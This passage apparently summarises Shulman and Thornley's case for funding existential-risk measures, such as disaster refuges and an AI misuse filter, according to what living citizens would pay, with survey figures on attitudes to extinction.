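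Refuges are the main exception, because they would save few living people in a disaster but might let survivors rebuild. Shulman and Thornley would count what citizens are willing to pay for refuges for moral reasons. If Americans would contribute an average of $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion annually on them. Shulman and Thornley cite a survey in which 23% of people considered extinction uniquely bad compared with a disaster that nearly wiped humanity out. The share rose to 50% when researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked them to imagine a much better future.

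This approach avoids the non-identity problem because the people whose preferences count are already alive. It could also change whether the example misuse filter is worth keeping. When a rival gives away an unfiltered model, the filter is worth only $100 million a year to living people, $150 million less than it costs. If it still slightly lowered the risk of extinction, and each inhabitant was willing to pay at least $0.50 a year for the sake of later generations, it would be worth keeping. But future people would receive only as much protection as living people chose to buy for them.
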